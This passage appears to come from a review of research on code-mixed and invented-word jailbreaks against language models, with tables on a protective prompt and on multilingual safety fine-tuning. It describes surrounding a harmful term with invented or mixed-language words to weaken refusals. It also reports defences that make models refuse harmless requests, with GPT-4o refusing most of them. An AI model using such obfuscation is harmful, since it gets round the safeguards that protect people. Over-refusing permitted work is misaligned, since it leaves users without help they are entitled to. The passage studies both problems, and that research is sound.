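In single-language requests, invented words at the highest density raised attack success by 7 points, compared with 4.5 points for mixtures without English. A second real language is therefore not needed to weaken refusals. Making the words around a harmful term unfamiliar may be enough, which would also fit Aswal and Jaiswal's results with respelled Hindi. The models seldom interpreted the invented words as something harmful. When invented words made up 10% of a request, GPT-4o replaced nearly all of them with real words, while Gemini identified most of them as odd, and attack success rose slightly for both.

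Confusion explains part of the drop in refusals. The share of deflected responses rose from 5% to 12% as the researchers added more invented words, so about half of the lost refusals became off-topic answers instead of harmful ones.

### The cost of a protective instruction

The same study tested an instruction for requests that mixed languages or contained strange words. The model was to work out silently what the user most likely meant, restate it in clear English and check the intent before answering. This amounts to translating the request first, but inside the model. Below, "answered" means that the model gave harmful content in response to a harmful request or carried out a harmless one. The averages cover all nine models and all language settings.

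| Model | Harmful requests answered: before / after | Harmless requests answered: before / after | Harmless requests refused: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8 / 7.7% | 75.8 / 32.0% | 21.5 / 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1 / 9.7% | 83.8 / 8.3% | 10.8 / 89.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 8.6 / 3.3% | 74.9 / 14.1% | 19.0 / 62.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.2 / 7.7% | 74.0 / 22.3% | 15.5 / 44.1% |
| Voxtral | 48.3 / 21.8% | 83.4 / 22.0% | 7.2 / 69.0% |
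| Average of nine | 18.4 / 12.5% | 63.9 / 19.0% | 25.7 / 59.1% |

The instruction prevented about 6 harmful answers for every 100 harmful requests, but it also prevented about 45 useful answers for every 100 harmless ones, so hardly any developer could use it. With the instruction, GPT-4o refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones, and Gemini gave more harmful answers than before. Gemma 4 and Voxtral became considerably safer, but each also stopped answering most harmless requests. Ceccatelli and colleagues describe the gains as modest and acknowledge that the instruction makes models too cautious.

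The harmless requests in JailbreakBench share their topics with the harmful ones, so the instruction would probably have less effect on questions about recipes or train times. But the models answered 64% of the same harmless JailbreakBench requests before receiving the instruction and 19% after, so the choice of requests can't explain the fall.

Ceccatelli and colleagues also report that, with the instruction, GPT-4o refused requests containing made-up words less often than requests without them. For requests with made-up words, adding the instruction still raised GPT-4o's refusals from 67.7% to 75.7% and lowered average attack success across the nine models from 24.6% to 15.2%. Atil and colleagues adapted a different protective prompt to ten languages and found that simple defences can work, depending on the language and the model.

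### Safety training in more languages

If models fail to refuse mixed requests because their safety training does not cover mixed text, adding such text is the obvious remedy. Aswal and Jaiswal came close to testing this when they trained part of Llama 3 to treat respelled Hindi-English requests like English ones, which halved attack success. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes a related experiment by Lim and colleagues with Singlish, an English-based creole that draws on Malay, Tamil and several Chinese languages. They trained a model first on examples of good responses and then on responses marked as good or bad, and its toxicity fell by 99%. However, reducing toxicity is a different goal from refusing dangerous requests, since a model can explain how to commit fraud in polite Singlish.

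There is more evidence on training with several separate languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) tests Qwen3 8B before and after ordinary supervised fine-tuning on requests from XSafety, a multilingual test set. On MultiJail, attack success fell from 22% to 9% in Bengali and from 13% to 4% in Arabic, both covered by XSafety. It also fell from 14% to 6% in Italian and from 10% to 3% in Thai, which XSafety does not include. Refusals can therefore carry over to languages that the model knows well but that were not in the fine-tuning data, and a mixture of two such languages might benefit in the same way.

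Results did not improve in every language. Attack success in Javanese rose from 20% to 36% on MultiJail, although it fell slightly on a second test set. In Swahili, it was about 95% both before and after training. Such a high rate from a small model suggests that the judge counted many confused answers as successful attacks. If so, safety training would be unlikely to lower the rate much.

Poor training examples can make models easier to jailbreak. In one study described in the review, a team trained open multilingual models on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini. Training on unfiltered responses raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 points, which the team attributes to ambiguous refusals that confused the smaller models.

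Refusal examples can also teach a model to refuse too much. After training on ordinary instructions had weakened Tiny Aya's refusals, Nikkumbh and colleagues tried two repairs with the same 47 refusal examples. One of them, SafeGrad, uses the examples to correct the changes that training makes to the model. It lowered the share of unsafe responses to harmful Korean requests by 8.4 percentage points compared with training without a repair, but the share was still 4.4 points higher than the original model's. The researchers detected no increase in refusals of harmless English requests with SafeGrad.

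The other repair was to add the 47 examples to the training data, once or in five copies. Either way, the model refused about 5 percentage points more of the harmless English requests than with SafeGrad, and it also refused more harmless requests in the other languages. Five copies seemed to reduce unsafe responses further than SafeGrad, but the guard model that labelled the responses may have been reacting to the explicit wording of the new refusals. SafeGrad also caused over-refusal in Granite, an IBM model, raising refusals of harmless English requests from 9.6% to between 22% and 25%.
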